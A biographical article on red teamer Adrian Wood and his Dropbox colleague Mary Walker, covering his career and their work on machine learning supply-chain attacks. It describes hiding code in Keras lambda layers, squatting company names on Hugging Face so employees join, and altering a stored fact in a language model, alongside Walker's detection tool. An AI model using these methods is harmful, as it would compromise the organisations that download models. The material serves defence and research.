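# Adrian Wood: his career in offensive security and his move into machine learning attacks

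## His career up to Dropbox, from speaker bios and his own account

Adrian Wood, who also works under the name threlfall, is a security engineer who attacks computer systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses before malicious attackers do. He founded a security consultancy in Australia, moved to the United States, worked for a large bank there and joined the file-storage company Dropbox in about 2022. He came to machine learning attacks from ordinary software security, and went on to demonstrate that a machine learning model can carry an attacker's code into the company that downloads it.

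At Dropbox, Wood joined a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation, with permission, to test its defences. Consultants do the same for paying clients. Penetration testing, which was his main work in Australia and his first at the bank, is usually narrower. The tester looks for flaws in a particular network or application and reports them, whereas a red team imitates a real intruder and tests whether the defenders notice. Wood also founded a bug bounty at the bank, a programme that pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. While at the bank, he took an interest in CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automated systems that build, test and release software.

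His later research concerns supply chain attacks, which reach a target through software or other components it gets from someone else. CI/CD systems are an obvious place for such an attack because they fetch outside components automatically, and anyone who controls these systems can alter a program before its release. Companies that work with AI also have machine learning pipelines, the systems they use to train, test, store and run their models, which often have access to sensitive data. Staff download many of those models from model repositories, sites such as Hugging Face where people share trained models.

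### A career told mostly by its subject

Nearly all the evidence for Wood's early career comes from Wood himself. Speakers normally write their own conference biographies, or at least supply the facts, and the fullest chronology comes from an interview he gave in early April 2024 to the podcast host Sean Martin for ITSPmagazine's *Confused Learning*. The interview took place a couple of weeks before he and his Dropbox colleague Mary Walker were due to speak at Black Hat Asia, a security conference. Agreement between a biography and the interview therefore shows that he has told a consistent story over several years, but it doesn't independently confirm that story.

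The interview's transcript is also unreliable. AI software produced it, and ITSPmagazine published it with a notice that it may contain inaccuracies. The speaker labels call Mary Walker "Mary Wood", and her speciality, incident response (investigating and containing security breaches), appears as "instant response". The software could also have got a year or a length of time wrong. The dates below are therefore approximate, even before allowing for Wood's own "about", which makes the one dated record from another source, a short one from 2017, more useful.

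### Consultant and company owner

Wood told ITSPmagazine that he started out "in about 2008 as an independent consultant". He mostly did web application security testing, with a little red teaming. He soon had more work than he could handle and set up a company. He ran it for about eight years, sold parts of it and moved to America.

He did not name the company in that conversation. The name, WHITEHACK, comes from his conference biographies, the oldest of which is UNC Charlotte's *Adrian Wood*, a speaker page for a cybersecurity symposium at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. It describes WHITEHACK as an Australian consultancy that specialised in penetration testing, and credits Wood with experience of network, application and physical security in several industries. (Physical security testing generally means trying to get past doors, locks and receptionists.)

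Later biographies emphasize red teaming instead. InfoconDB's *Adrian Wood / threlfall*, an entry in an online catalogue of security conferences, describes him as a "red team consultant" at WHITEHACK. Both descriptions can be true, since a small consultancy takes the jobs its clients offer. But the oldest biography puts penetration testing first, and Wood said in 2024 that he did only "a little bit of red teaming" in those years. He probably chose the red team label partly because of the job he held when he wrote the later text.

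The accounts also differ on how the company ended. Wood said in the interview that he sold "parts" of it, while according to the UNC Charlotte biography WHITEHACK passed to "a large advisory group". Both could describe the same sale if, for example, the buyer took only the client contracts, but neither gives the buyer's name, the price or the date. Only that biography mentions that Wood had held an adjunct position, normally a part-time or honorary one, as a network security analyst in the science and technology school at the University of New England in Australia. It is unclear how long he held the position or whether he taught.

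### The bank

Wood said in the ITSPmagazine interview that after the move he worked for a large bank, first in "an application security research team" and later on a red team. He did not name the bank, and his later biographies do not name it either. The UNC Charlotte page lists it as Wells Fargo, where he was then doing application penetration testing.

That page is undated, but the symposium's own records give the year as 2017. UNC Charlotte's *2017 Speakers* (2017) lists "Adrian Wood, Wells Fargo", and UNC Charlotte's *2017 Agenda* (2017) places his talk in a morning session. This is the best evidence for any of his early jobs. The organisers kept the list, a manager from the same bank shared the stage with him, and a hacking contest under the Wells Fargo name ran through most of the day, so it would have been hard for him to lie about working there. The date also fits his spoken account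 well. If he founded a company soon after 2008 and ran it for about eight years, that would have taken him to 2016 or 2017.

His fellow speaker, Chris Howser, managed four teams of application penetration testers, according to UNC Charlotte's *Chris Howser*. Wood very likely belonged to one of them, though this isn't in either man's biography. They spoke on "Managing Application Zero Day Vulnerabilities". A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that becomes known, to attackers or to everyone, before the software's maker has a fix ready.

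The abstract opens with the question of how the growing number of dependencies leaves a company exposed. Dependencies are the components, usually written by strangers, that a program relies on. A large bank runs many applications, and dozens of them may contain the same flawed component. When a flaw is announced, the bank has to work out which applications contain the component, whether an attacker can reach the flaw in each one, and how to protect the exposed applications until a fix is available. Howser and Wood proposed to cover this from both a management and an engineering perspective. Their jobs suggest that Howser covered management and Wood covered engineering.

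More specifically, they argued in the abstract that the announcements vendors and researchers issue in an emergency have shortcomings, so a company needs adversarial simulation, which means acting out the attack, to understand what a flaw means for its own systems. An advisory can describe a flaw in general terms, but the bank has to test its own applications to learn whether it is in danger. The two speakers also promised to discuss rapid testing and the automation of testing tools, presumably because the bank would need the results quickly.

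This is Wood's only talk outside machine learning for which both a title and an abstract survive in these records. It is also the earliest sign in them of a concern that runs through his later work, the risk a company takes on when it uses other people's code. The 2017 talk was about defending against accidental flaws in that code, while Wood later approached the same dependence as an attacker, planting flaws deliberately.

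His biography of that year gives his interests as web and mobile application security and cryptography, which he used for "bug bounty hunting", looking for flaws in companies' systems as an outsider in return for a reward. InfoconDB credits him with later founding the bank's own bug bounty programme. That job ordinarily involves deciding which systems outsiders may test, checking whether their reports are real and setting the payments. The claim that he founded it rests on this single biography, which gives no launch date and no figures for reports or payouts. Wood did not mention the programme in the interview.

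The InfoconDB entry also lists his most senior title at the bank, lead engineer for an offensive research team, and the areas his interests had moved to: application security, CI/CD security and container security. A container packages an application with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same way on any machine. CI/CD systems often build and deploy containers. Both give an attacker a way to reach many applications at once, whereas a traditional penetration tester would take them one by one.

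The order of Wood's roles at the bank is partly guesswork. He was an application penetration tester in 2017. The "application security research team" he described in the interview is probably the same group as the "offensive research team" in the biography, and the red team came after it. But the biographies don't mention a red team at the bank, and Wood didn't say in the interview that he had led anything. The unnamed bank in the later accounts is very likely Wells Fargo, since Wood spoke of one large bank between his company and Dropbox, and he worked at Wells Fargo during that time, though none of the sources state this outright. If so, he spent about five years there, from 2016 or 2017 to 2022.

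### Dropbox

Wood told ITSPmagazine in April 2024 that he had joined Dropbox's red team "about two years ago", which suggests he started in the first half of 2022, give or take some months. The interview is the only source for the date, since the biographies confirm the employer and the team but don't say when he joined. His appearance beside Walker, a Dropbox engineer, makes it reasonably certain that he worked there.

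A second speaker page from the Charlotte symposium, again UNC Charlotte's *Adrian Wood*, describes him as a "Red Team Member" at Dropbox who had recently researched supply chain attacks on CI/CD and machine learning systems. Its summary of his earlier career repeats the InfoconDB text almost word for word but omits the bug bounty programme. Wood evidently kept one biography and revised it over time, so the two pages count as a single source for the claims about WHITEHACK and the bank.

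The newer page adds a list of places where he had spoken by then, including Black Hat Asia, the hacker convention DEF CON (30 and 31), DEF CON's AI Village, which has its own programme, and a smaller conference called CackalackyCon. It describes his talks as covering supply chain attacks "and more", but gives no titles. What he said at DEF CON 30 and at CackalackyCon remains unknown. DEF CON 30 took place in Las Vegas from 11 to 14 August 2022, only months after he seems to have changed jobs. InfoconDB's *DEF CON 30* includes a workshop on CI/CD security, a subject that would fit his interests at the time, but it names no speakers and nothing connects the workshop with Wood.

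The latest firmly dated evidence of Wood's employer is a MLSecOps Podcast episode of 17 June 2024, *Practical Offensive and Adversarial ML for Red Teams*, which describes him as a Dropbox red teamer. In it he talked with two researchers from the security company Protect AI. The newer Charlotte biography is undated but may be somewhat later. It lists Black Hat Asia among his past talks, so it was written after April 2024. *AI Red Teaming, Model Poisoning Attacks, and Where Defenders Should Focus*, an episode of the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, describes him as a hacker, researcher and expert red teamer but doesn't name his employer. Wood was therefore at Dropbox in June 2024, and probably for a while after that, but it is unclear whether he was still there in 2025 or 2026.

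## How he came to attack machine learning pipelines, from his own writing and talks

Wood used machine learning models for years before he thought of attacking anyone with them. He told ITSPmagazine in 2024 that he had been running them "for a bunch of reasons since like 2018", which would have been during his time at the bank. He assumed that a model was just a large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output, and he realised only much later that many models are also programs.

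Machine learning models become programs because of how people share them. Training produces a long list of numbers, which can't do anything by themselves. To share them, a developer has to package them so that another computer can load and run them, and in several popular file formats the package can contain any code. Loading or using such a file runs the code. A malicious model is a model file with an attacker's code hidden in it, and it can still give correct answers while that code runs.

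Machine learning pipelines were an attractive target because they hold sensitive data. In *You sound … confused anyways*, the slides for a talk he gave at DEF CON in August 2023, Wood pointed out that engineers need restricted data to do their jobs, so an intruder in the pipeline can read a lot of it without standing out.

His other reason was timing. He told ITSPmagazine that people were rushing to bring products to market and spend venture capital, which gave attackers good opportunities to slip something past them. He probably meant the rush that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since the host, Sean Martin, had just asked him about it. If so, he took up the subject after joining Dropbox and had results to present within about nine months.

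Wood gave this account well after the event, but he didn't make up either reason for the interview, since both appear in his material from 2023. The slides include the point that models are not mere functions, and the blog post he published with them recommended taking advantage of the hype around AI.

His earlier work on CI/CD probably mattered too, though he didn't list it as a reason. He compared his attacks to dependency confusion, which the researcher Alex Birsan made famous. In that attack, someone publishes a component under the same name as one that a company uses privately, and the company's automated systems fetch the wrong one. Machine learning pipelines fetch models automatically in much the same way. Wood admitted in the interview that he was no expert in altering models, so it helped that he could start from a kind of attack he already understood.

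### The 2023 field tests

A malicious model is harmless until somebody runs it, so Wood needed a way to get one into a company. He tried several methods at once against many kinds of targets, and one method worked much better than he expected.

Hugging Face lets users set up "organizations", shared accounts where colleagues keep their models. Wood registered accounts in the names of companies that didn't yet have one. This is namespace squatting, which he also calls organization confusion. At first he wanted the famous names only to make his own uploads look trustworthy. Then software and machine learning engineers from those companies found the accounts, assumed they belonged to their employers and asked to join. Wood let them in and, as administrator, could see and change any models they uploaded, including private ones.

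Hugging Face had a "verified" mark for genuine organisations at the time. Wood didn't notice it for most of his testing, and in his experience its absence didn't deter anyone.

He wrote his test code to attack only the companies he was targeting, partly to spare strangers who might download the models and partly to make the code harder for security researchers to find. Defenders at one organisation still noticed an early version running in a machine learning pipeline. In a note that Wood reproduced on his slides, the investigator wrote that "this behavior may be expected due to machine learning training" and suggested asking whether the user had meant to train a model, but nobody took the matter further. Wood gave this as one of his reasons for publishing, because he took it as a sign that defenders did not understand the danger.

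The investigator had the evidence and was right that machine learning systems often run unfamiliar code, but this made it easy to dismiss an actual intrusion. This is the most informative detail in Wood's account, though it is a single case from an organisation he did not name, so it can't show how often defenders would make the same mistake.

The case also shows that Wood's code ran inside at least one organisation. Because he used several techniques at the same time, his account doesn't establish whether he ever got in by altering a model that an employee had uploaded to a squatted account. Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024), a news report based on interviews with Wood and Walker, says only that he "could have" tampered with such models. Wood wrote in 2024 that squatting was the most effective way he had found to put malicious models in front of people, but that doesn't show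 how often it led to a break-in.

Neither Wood nor anyone else has published how many names he registered, how many employees asked to join or how many companies he got into. Most of the companies other than Dropbox are unnamed. Wood wrote in August 2023 that he had already earned several bounties with the technique and was waiting for more, but none of the companies has confirmed paying him. Confirmed payments would be good evidence for his account, because companies normally check a report before they pay for it.

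The best outside evidence for Wood's account comes from Protect AI. Its *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports squatted Hugging Face accounts in the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and several other large companies, which the firm found while examining more than 500,000 models. Its researchers, like Wood, thought the missing verification mark was easy to overlook. Protect AI sells protection against malicious models, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but anyone can easily check a squatted name. The finding confirms that people squatted on company names, but not that employees asked to join, which was the surprising part of Wood's story. Some of the accounts may have belonged to Wood or other testers.

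In April 2025 MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, added the tests to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry credits "threlfall_hax" and classes the tests as an exercise rather than a real incident. It cites only Wood's own blog post, so MITRE evidently found his account credible and useful but added no evidence of its own. The entry dates the exercise to 23 August 2023, which can't be right because Wood had published the results about two weeks earlier.

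### Bug bounties and the Dropbox red team

Wood did this work both as a bug bounty hunter and in his red team job, and his accounts don't clearly separate the two. In the ITSPmagazine interview, he said he had squatted the name of Dropbox "and some other companies in Bug Bounty". The other companies were therefore bug bounty targets, while the Dropbox test was most likely part of his red team job. A March 2024 blog post supports this reading, since he wrote there that he had used malicious models in both roles.

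A bounty hunter has permission to do little more than prove that a flaw exists, whereas a red team may carry on as a real intruder would. Wood also showed that an attacker with access to a company's models could change a fact stored in a language model. He told bounty hunters to stop well before that point, so he probably did this as a red teamer or in a setup of his own.

Wood's accounts are good evidence of his own path, including what he noticed and in what order, but they contain little about Dropbox and don't document any decision by its red team. He did not say who approved the test of the company's name, whether the red team had planned it or what the company changed afterwards. He may have brought the idea to the team, or the team may have asked him to look into machine learning.

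### From the DEF CON talk to the Offensive ML Playbook

Wood published his results on 8 August 2023 in a long post on his blog for red teams and bounty hunters. The post accompanied his 25-minute talk at DEF CON 31, which the official programme, AI Village's *DEFCON 31*, lists for 15:00 on the Saturday. The talk was titled "you sound confused, anyways - thanks for the jewels", a pun on confusion attacks and on "crown jewels", security jargon for a company's most valuable data. The slides carry the Twitter name "whitehacksec", after his old consultancy, which helps to confirm that the blogger threlfall and the Adrian Wood of the conference biographies are the same man.

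Other speakers also covered the subject. On the Friday, Marta Janus had given an overview of model file formats that attackers can exploit, in a slot more than twice as long as Wood's, and another pair of speakers had presented a large study of vulnerabilities on Hugging Face. Specialists already knew that a model could contain hostile code. Wood added an attacker's experience of getting such a model to the people who would run it. His most effective method relied on a misleading account name and required no advanced machine learning.

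Less than three months later, on 26 October 2023, he launched the *Offensive ML Playbook*, a free online collection of attacks on machine learning systems. In the launch post, *Offsec ML Playbook* (2023), he wrote that the playbook should make it simpler to decide how to target machine learning in an organisation. The most complete part covered supply chain attacks.

On the home page of the *Offensive ML Playbook* (2023), Wood explained that most writing about attacks on machine learning came from academics, and he wanted something a red team could use during a job. He favoured attacks with working code over research papers and said he had generally tested what he included. He also admitted that some pages were little more than conference notes, so readers can't assume he checked every entry equally well.

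Wood gave a more personal motive in another blog post, *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients* (2024). He wrote that since the 2023 Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security, he had been "frantically" trying to understand, contribute to and promote the use of machine learning in attacks, because he thought people underrated machine learning as a target. He also discussed what inspired the Playbook on The MLSecOps Podcast in June 2024, but the published episode notes mention the topic without giving his answer.

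### Advice to Hugging Face and to defenders

By early 2024 security companies were regularly reporting malicious models on Hugging Face, and Wood recognised some of his own test files in their articles. He responded on 4 March 2024 with *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, which argued that everyone was concentrating on the wrong part of the problem. Since a model is a program, he expected there would probably always be some hostile ones on the site, whatever Hugging Face did. He worried less about a hostile file that nobody would open than about the features that helped an attacker get one opened.

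Wood put the way Hugging Face organisations worked at the top of the list. Anyone could create one under any unused name, with any email address, and invite a company's staff. The invitation came from Hugging Face, so it looked official. Wood asked the site to send invitations in the name of the user behind them and to check more strictly who could create an organisation, for example by requiring an email address from the company's domain. He also suggested looking for people who ran several accounts from the same session. He wrote that he and his fellow testers had often been too lazy to use separate sessions for their accounts, and that he had seen real attackers make the same mistake.

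These proposals would make squatting harder without requiring Hugging Face to recognise every hostile file, which is much more difficult. They would not stop an attacker who took over a genuine account, which Wood expected real criminals to do, as they had on npm, a repository of JavaScript software. He recommended compulsory two-factor authentication for the owners of popular models. It is unclear whether Hugging Face adopted any of this because of him. He had been in contact with its security team, whom he thanked in August 2023 for quickly answering a question about organisations.

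Wood had written mainly for other attackers in 2023, but in 2024, including in the March post, he addressed defenders more often. On The MLSecOps Podcast in June, he discussed data leaks through malicious models and the rise of language models that act as agents. On Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, apparently that summer, he compared attacks on models with other supply chain attacks and talked about misconceptions around AI threats. The hosts also asked him where defenders should begin, and the episode notes stress understanding one's own business and its machine learning pipelines.

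Wood also kept updating the Playbook. Version 2.0.0 appeared on 26 October 2024, exactly a year after the first. By then it had a section on defence, and Wood had matched almost all of its supply chain attacks and attacks on models to entries in MITRE's ATLAS, so that security teams could look them up under standard names. In January 2026 the home page still listed this version as the latest. There is no sign of a later blog post or talk by Wood on the subject, although he may have continued the work privately, as red teams usually do.

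## The work with Mary Walker, from their interview, press coverage and the released tool

Mary Walker, Wood's colleague at Dropbox, studied his attacks from the defender's side. She worked out how to find models containing hidden code and wrote a tool to do it, which Dropbox published. She and Wood presented their work together at two conferences in early 2024. Much of the evidence again comes from Walker and Wood themselves, but the tool is public, so anyone can check what it does.

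### Walker's career

Walker told ITSPmagazine in April 2024 that she had been in security for "six, seven years", which suggests she started around 2017 or 2018. She began on a red team, doing validation testing, which generally means checking that a company's defences work. She soon moved to malware analysis (taking malicious programs apart to see what they do) and digital forensics (recovering evidence from computers after a breach). She had spent most of her career since then in incident response and other defensive work.

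Walker's biography for *A cactus coup at the goldrush saloon*, a talk she gave with Wood in February 2024, mentions Amazon, where she built tools for security teams and automated forensic work on AWS, the company's cloud service. Her biography for *AI security backdoors and poisoned data* (2024), MySecurity TV's interview with the pair, lists a major online retailer (presumably Amazon), the red team of a US bank and an energy company's security operations centre, which watches the company's systems for signs of attack.

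If that list starts with her latest job, as such lists often do, Walker was at the energy company before she joined a red team. That doesn't quite fit what she said in the ITSPmagazine interview, but she may have left out a short first job, or the list may be in no particular order. Wood had also worked on a red team at a US bank. Neither of Walker's biographies names her bank, so it is unclear whether they had worked for the same one.

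Walker worked on Dropbox's threat intelligence team, which studies attackers and their methods. She split her time between research, mostly on machine learning, and building tools to help her team work faster. She had known almost nothing about machine learning before the project with Wood. She told ITSPmagazine that Dropbox gave her the opportunity to do more research, which was how she started working with him.

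### Who did what

Wood worked on the attacks and Walker worked on detecting them. According to the abstract of their February talk, he would show how he had spread malicious models, and she would explain how to detect them and how she had built a system to analyse thousands of models. She had also documented how model files are put together, so that forensic investigators would know where to look.

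The work seems to have begun with Wood's writing. Dropbox's *Bhakti*, the public page for Walker's tool, describes a search by Walker's threat intelligence team for malicious models across Hugging Face in 2023 and into 2024. According to the page, the work "coalesced" after Wood began to publish on the subject. The page links to a post of his whose web address is dated 30 March 2023, more than four months before his DEF CON talk. Walker's team was therefore following up research that a colleague had already made public. It is unclear whether the two had planned a joint project by then.

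Walker told ITSPmagazine that defenders needed to get involved because many organisations did not think of models as a way for malware to enter their production systems. She thought this was why Wood had been so successful. Another demonstration of the attack would have done little to help an investigator who had never opened a model file. Walker knew what such an investigator would need and had recently been in the same position. She said she was a little surprised, once she started her research, to find that what Wood was saying was all true.

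Her main technical example was Keras, a popular library for building models. A model consists of layers, each of which processes the data and passes it on. Keras includes a "lambda layer", where developers can put their own code, for instance to do a small calculation during training. An attacker can put hostile code there instead. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a report by the software security company JFrog, confirms that lambda layers can run code and ranks Keras models as the second most common type on Hugging Face.

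Walker stressed that the lambda layer is a legitimate feature that people need, so a defender can't treat every one as an attack. She saw the same difficulty with models that an intruder has altered. Wood had altered his language model with an ordinary adjustment tool, which could, for example, make it answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Walker pointed out that companies adjust their own models with such tools every so often, so even with excellent logs, an investigator could tell only that somebody had changed the model. The investigator would still have to find out whether the company had intended the change.

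### The talk at Black Hat Asia

Wood and Walker first presented the project on 17 February 2024, in an hour-long session at CactusCon, a security conference in Arizona. On 18 April they gave a talk called "Confused Learning: Supply Chain Attacks through Machine Learning Models" at Black Hat Asia in Singapore. A review board selected all of the more than 40 briefings there, including theirs, according to Black Hat (2024). Specialists outside Dropbox therefore found the proposal interesting, though a review board doesn't normally repeat the research.

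The two talks evidently had much in common. Class Central, a course directory that lists Black Hat's recording of the April talk, describes a session on how to hide malware in a model, how to distribute it and what an attacker can steal afterwards. The session also covered how to analyse suspicious models and hunt for them. The CactusCon abstract lists nearly the same topics. Both descriptions mention the compromise of major companies without naming any, so neither adds evidence for Wood's field tests.

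Wood made his boldest claim to ITSPmagazine, saying that the work "thoroughly debunks" much of the attacks' supposed difficulty and that anyone who could operate a command and control system could carry them out. Such systems let an attacker direct compromised machines remotely, and Wood reckoned that most hackers could use one. His own experience partly supports him, since he was no expert in altering models, but he had been breaking into companies professionally for about 15 years. His success shows that an experienced attacker can carry out the attacks without much knowledge of machine learning, but it doesn't show that they are easy.

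Walker hoped the audience would include incident responders and anyone who had to defend a machine learning system. She called it an entry-level talk and told people not to be put off if they knew nothing about the subject. Wood also wanted to reach managers and governance staff, because companies have legal reasons to track where their models come from and because there was a new ISO standard for AI. He probably meant ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

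### Their advice to companies

Wood's simplest suggestion in the ITSPmagazine interview was that companies check who owns their name on Hugging Face. Many businesses already buy domain names similar to their own to prevent misuse, and he thought they should do the same on model repositories. This costs almost nothing and would have stopped his most effective method, though it doesn't help when an employee downloads a bad model from a stranger. Walker considered that a real risk, and told Dark Reading that a model from "some random person" would often suddenly become popular on Hugging Face.

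For that problem, Wood recommended finding out where staff get their models. He said most companies had learned to restrict direct downloads from public software repositories and make developers use an internal store instead, and he wanted them to do the same for models. He also warned about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that a company doesn't know about, and thought the consequences might take a year or two to appear.

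His most demanding proposal was an AI bill of materials, a record of where a model came from and how each version was trained and tested. He admitted that the idea was very new and that most organisations had not yet managed the equivalent for ordinary software, but he argued that some companies already had the beginnings of one. A company that trains models on European customers' data may have to remove a person's data on request and retrain the model, so it should already be keeping detailed records. A security team could use the same records to spot a new model version that had skipped the usual experiments and tests.

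This is a clever argument because companies can find a new use for records they should already have. But it depends on those records being complete, and Wood gave no example of a company that had caught an attack this way. He thought most companies probably did nothing to look for poisoned models.

Their advice to MySecurity TV in Singapore on the day of the talk was more about what happens after an attack. They said companies should understand their machine learning systems, keep proper logs, and have an incident response plan that they practise in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imaginary breach. The published notes don't separate the two speakers' answers, but much of this sounds like Walker's side of the work.

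### Dark Reading's article

Dark Reading, a security news site, previewed the talk on 18 March 2024, a month before it took place. The article is the main press account of the project but is only partly independent. Its description of namespace squatting, including the engineers who asked to join Wood's accounts, comes from Wood. It quotes nobody from the companies concerned or from Hugging Face. Because it was published before the talk, it also can't be used to confirm what the pair said on stage.

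The article does cite other people's work to show that the general danger was real. JFrog had found a model on Hugging Face that gave an attacker full control of the victim's machine when loaded, and the security company HiddenLayer had hidden ransomware in a model. (The article dates HiddenLayer's work to 2020, probably by mistake, since the company was founded only in 2022.) Both cases involved pickle, a common format for saving Python data that can also carry code, whereas Wood's demonstration used Keras. They support his point that models can carry malware, but not his claims about how to get people to run it.

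Dark Reading took JFrog's discovery as a sign that real attackers had become interested in model repositories. Wood had been more cautious two weeks earlier, writing in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that he thought many of the "malicious" files on Hugging Face at the time belonged to bounty hunters and red teamers like himself. The model JFrog found was probably not his, given its different format, but a malicious file on the site was weak evidence that a criminal was responsible for it.

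Dark Reading quoted Walker on why model repositories attract attackers, but the article left out her detection work and the tool she was about to release.

### Bhakti

The tool is called bhakti, after something in the *Final Fantasy* video games. Wood told ITSPmagazine that Walker created it, and his OffSec ML Playbook also credits her. Dropbox owns the copyright and lets anyone use the code under an open-source licence.

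Bhakti has three parts. The first is a set of scripts. The main script checks a model, either on the user's own computer or on Hugging Face, for a lambda layer. If it finds one, it tries to extract the code so that an analyst can read it. The second is a set of three rules for YARA, a program that malware analysts use to search files for telltale patterns. One rule flags any Keras model with a lambda layer. Another flags models whose lambda layer uses a particular Python library for contacting websites, and the last flags those whose lambda layer uses a particular library for starting other programs.

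The third part sets up the necessary machines on AWS, which Walker knew well from her time at Amazon. A user can create a lab for examining suspicious models or a system that monitors Hugging Face and checks new models automatically.

Bhakti finds code, but a person has to decide whether it is hostile. The broadest rule will flag harmless models, while the two narrower ones will miss any attack that doesn't use those libraries. The tool also handles only Keras models built on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, so it would not have caught the pickle file that JFrog found. Keras was still a sensible place to start, because Wood had written about that format and the Hugging Face scanning that JFrog described was for pickle files.

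Wood said in the interview that they had "pretty excellent data" on the tool's results and ease of use, but he gave no figures. Dropbox's page also gives no figures for how many models the team checked, how many were malicious or how often the tool raised a false alarm. The "thousands" of models in the CactusCon abstract describes the scale Walker designed her system for, not its accuracy. Without figures on the tool's results, nobody outside Dropbox can tell how well bhakti worked in practice. Walker was modest about it, telling ITSPmagazine that she was not a developer, and the project page calls the collection "scrappy tooling".

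She hoped that other people would improve the code and write more rules, but this doesn't seem to have happened. The *Bhakti* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source projects, shows that Dropbox created the repository on 1 March 2024 and last changed the code on 15 April, three days before the talk. By June 2025, 14 people had bookmarked the project, but nobody had made a public copy of it on GitHub, which is normally the first step for outside contributors. According to Ecosyste.ms, Dropbox had not formally archived the project, but it had three recorded changes, the last more than a year earlier, and was effectively unmaintained.

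The MySecurity TV interview is the last known joint appearance by Wood and Walker. Wood gave his later podcast interviews without her, and there is no known later writing by Walker on malicious models. She may have continued the work inside Dropbox, where her research that spring focused mainly on machine learning.
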